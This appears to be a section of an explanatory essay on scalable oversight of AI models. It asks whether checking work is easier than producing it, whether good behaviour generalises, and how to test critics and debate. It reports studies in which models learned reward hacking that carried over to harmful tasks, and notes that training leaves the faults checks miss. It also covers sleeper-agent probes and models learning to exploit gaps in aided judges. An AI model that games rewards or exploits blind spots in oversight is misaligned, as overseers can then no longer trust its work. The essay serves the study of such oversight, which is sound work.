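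The comparison with NP is partly circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Saunders and colleagues also chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques of them were easy to evaluate. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking work isn't, in general, easier than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, because they can choose a simple one, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth also points to everyday products with serious flaws that buyers don't notice, such as portable air conditioners with one hose, which blow cool air at their owners but draw warm air into the house from outside.

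The two sides are partly talking about different checks. If f is the program and g is what it should calculate, then

the program is wrong if f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

the program is right if f(x) = g(x) for every input x

One failing input proves that a program is wrong, and anyone who knows the right result can confirm it. Proving that the program is right means ruling out every possible failure. Critics and debaters can make it much easier to show that a program is wrong by supplying the failing input. They help less in showing that it is right, because a critic that finds nothing may have missed a bug.

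Faults are easier to demonstrate in some kinds of output than in others. A viewer who can't draw a tennis racket can still point to a bent one, so Leike's view fits visible flaws in images very well. In a robot video, a critic can point to the moment when the gripper misses the handle. In a report, it can set a false claim beside its source, and an opponent in a debate can quote the passage that the report left out. A poor research plan may have no single fault to show, and the experts who scored plans for lung cancer research couldn't agree on a ranking. Wentworth's view is a better fit for research plans and for images with invisible flaws, such as the street map with a hidden photograph.

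Training also makes checking harder. A model in training repeats whatever passes review, so the faults that remain are the ones earlier checks missed.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers wouldn't have to check everything if a model that learned to behave well on checkable work also behaved well on other work. Some skills do carry over. CriticGPT was trained mainly on code with planted bugs, but it also looked for faults in "flawless" answers, most of which weren't about code. Burns and colleagues found that strong models can do better than the imperfect labels they learn from, though they tend to copy predictable errors in those labels.

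Reward hacking can also carry over from one task to another. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four kinds of task with flawed rewards, including some that rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear. The model then exploited flawed rewards 2.6 times as often as before on four other kinds of task. In a later experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to exploit rewards on tasks where this did only minor harm. On tasks where the exploit would do serious harm, its success rate rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The second experiment used artificial tasks with similar structures, and the model was told how the reward worked, so the increase may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a hack that a developer ignores as harmless in one task may affect the model's behaviour in others.

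Training for good behaviour has had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

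In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found wide effects from some kinds of training and narrow effects from others. A developer can't assume that a model which behaves well on checkable work will also behave well on work that nobody can check. Penalising only the hacks that people can see may leave the less visible ones in place, a possibility that *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* lists as an open question.

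### How to test an oversight method

A good test uses subtle errors that the researchers know about and the judges don't. The easiest way to get such errors is to plant them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the wrong ratings and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They often left their own rating unchanged after spotting a problem, so a test should record both whether people notice an error and what they do about it.

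Planted errors differ from those that training produces. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more serious and harder for people to spot than bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's work. The sleeper-agent probe, by contrast, detected planted flaws almost perfectly but failed on flaws that arose in training. Researchers should therefore include natural errors too, such as faults found in programs only after they had passed review.

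A test should report the false positive rate together with the share of correct work that judges accept. Accuracy alone can hide the fact that a tool merely makes people more suspicious. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI ratings are wrong, and a company discards those that experts dispute. If experts dispute ratings at the rates in *EduPanel*, about 11 wrong ratings and 72 correct ones remain. The share that is wrong falls from 20 to about 13 per cent, but the company also loses about eight correct ratings.

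Tests of a tool should use tasks that people fail without help, and should include a control group that has the same time but no tool. Hiding a passage from the judges is an easy way to create such a task, but it mainly tests how well the tool finds evidence. To test whether the tool also helps people understand difficult work, researchers could give non-specialists all the evidence on a technical question that specialists have settled.

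Finally, researchers should train a model against the aided judges and then measure the false positive rate again. A critic may help people catch today's errors and still leave gaps that a model can learn to exploit. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings that people gave with and without a critic's help, but they found it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases.

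Measuring whether a critic helps also takes a lot of human time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers approved 48 per cent of a trained model's wrong programs. Suppose a critic lowered that to 38 per cent. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need reviews of about 380 wrong programs with the critic and 380 without it. At 50 minutes per program, those reviews would take about 630 hours, not counting time spent reviewing correct programs.
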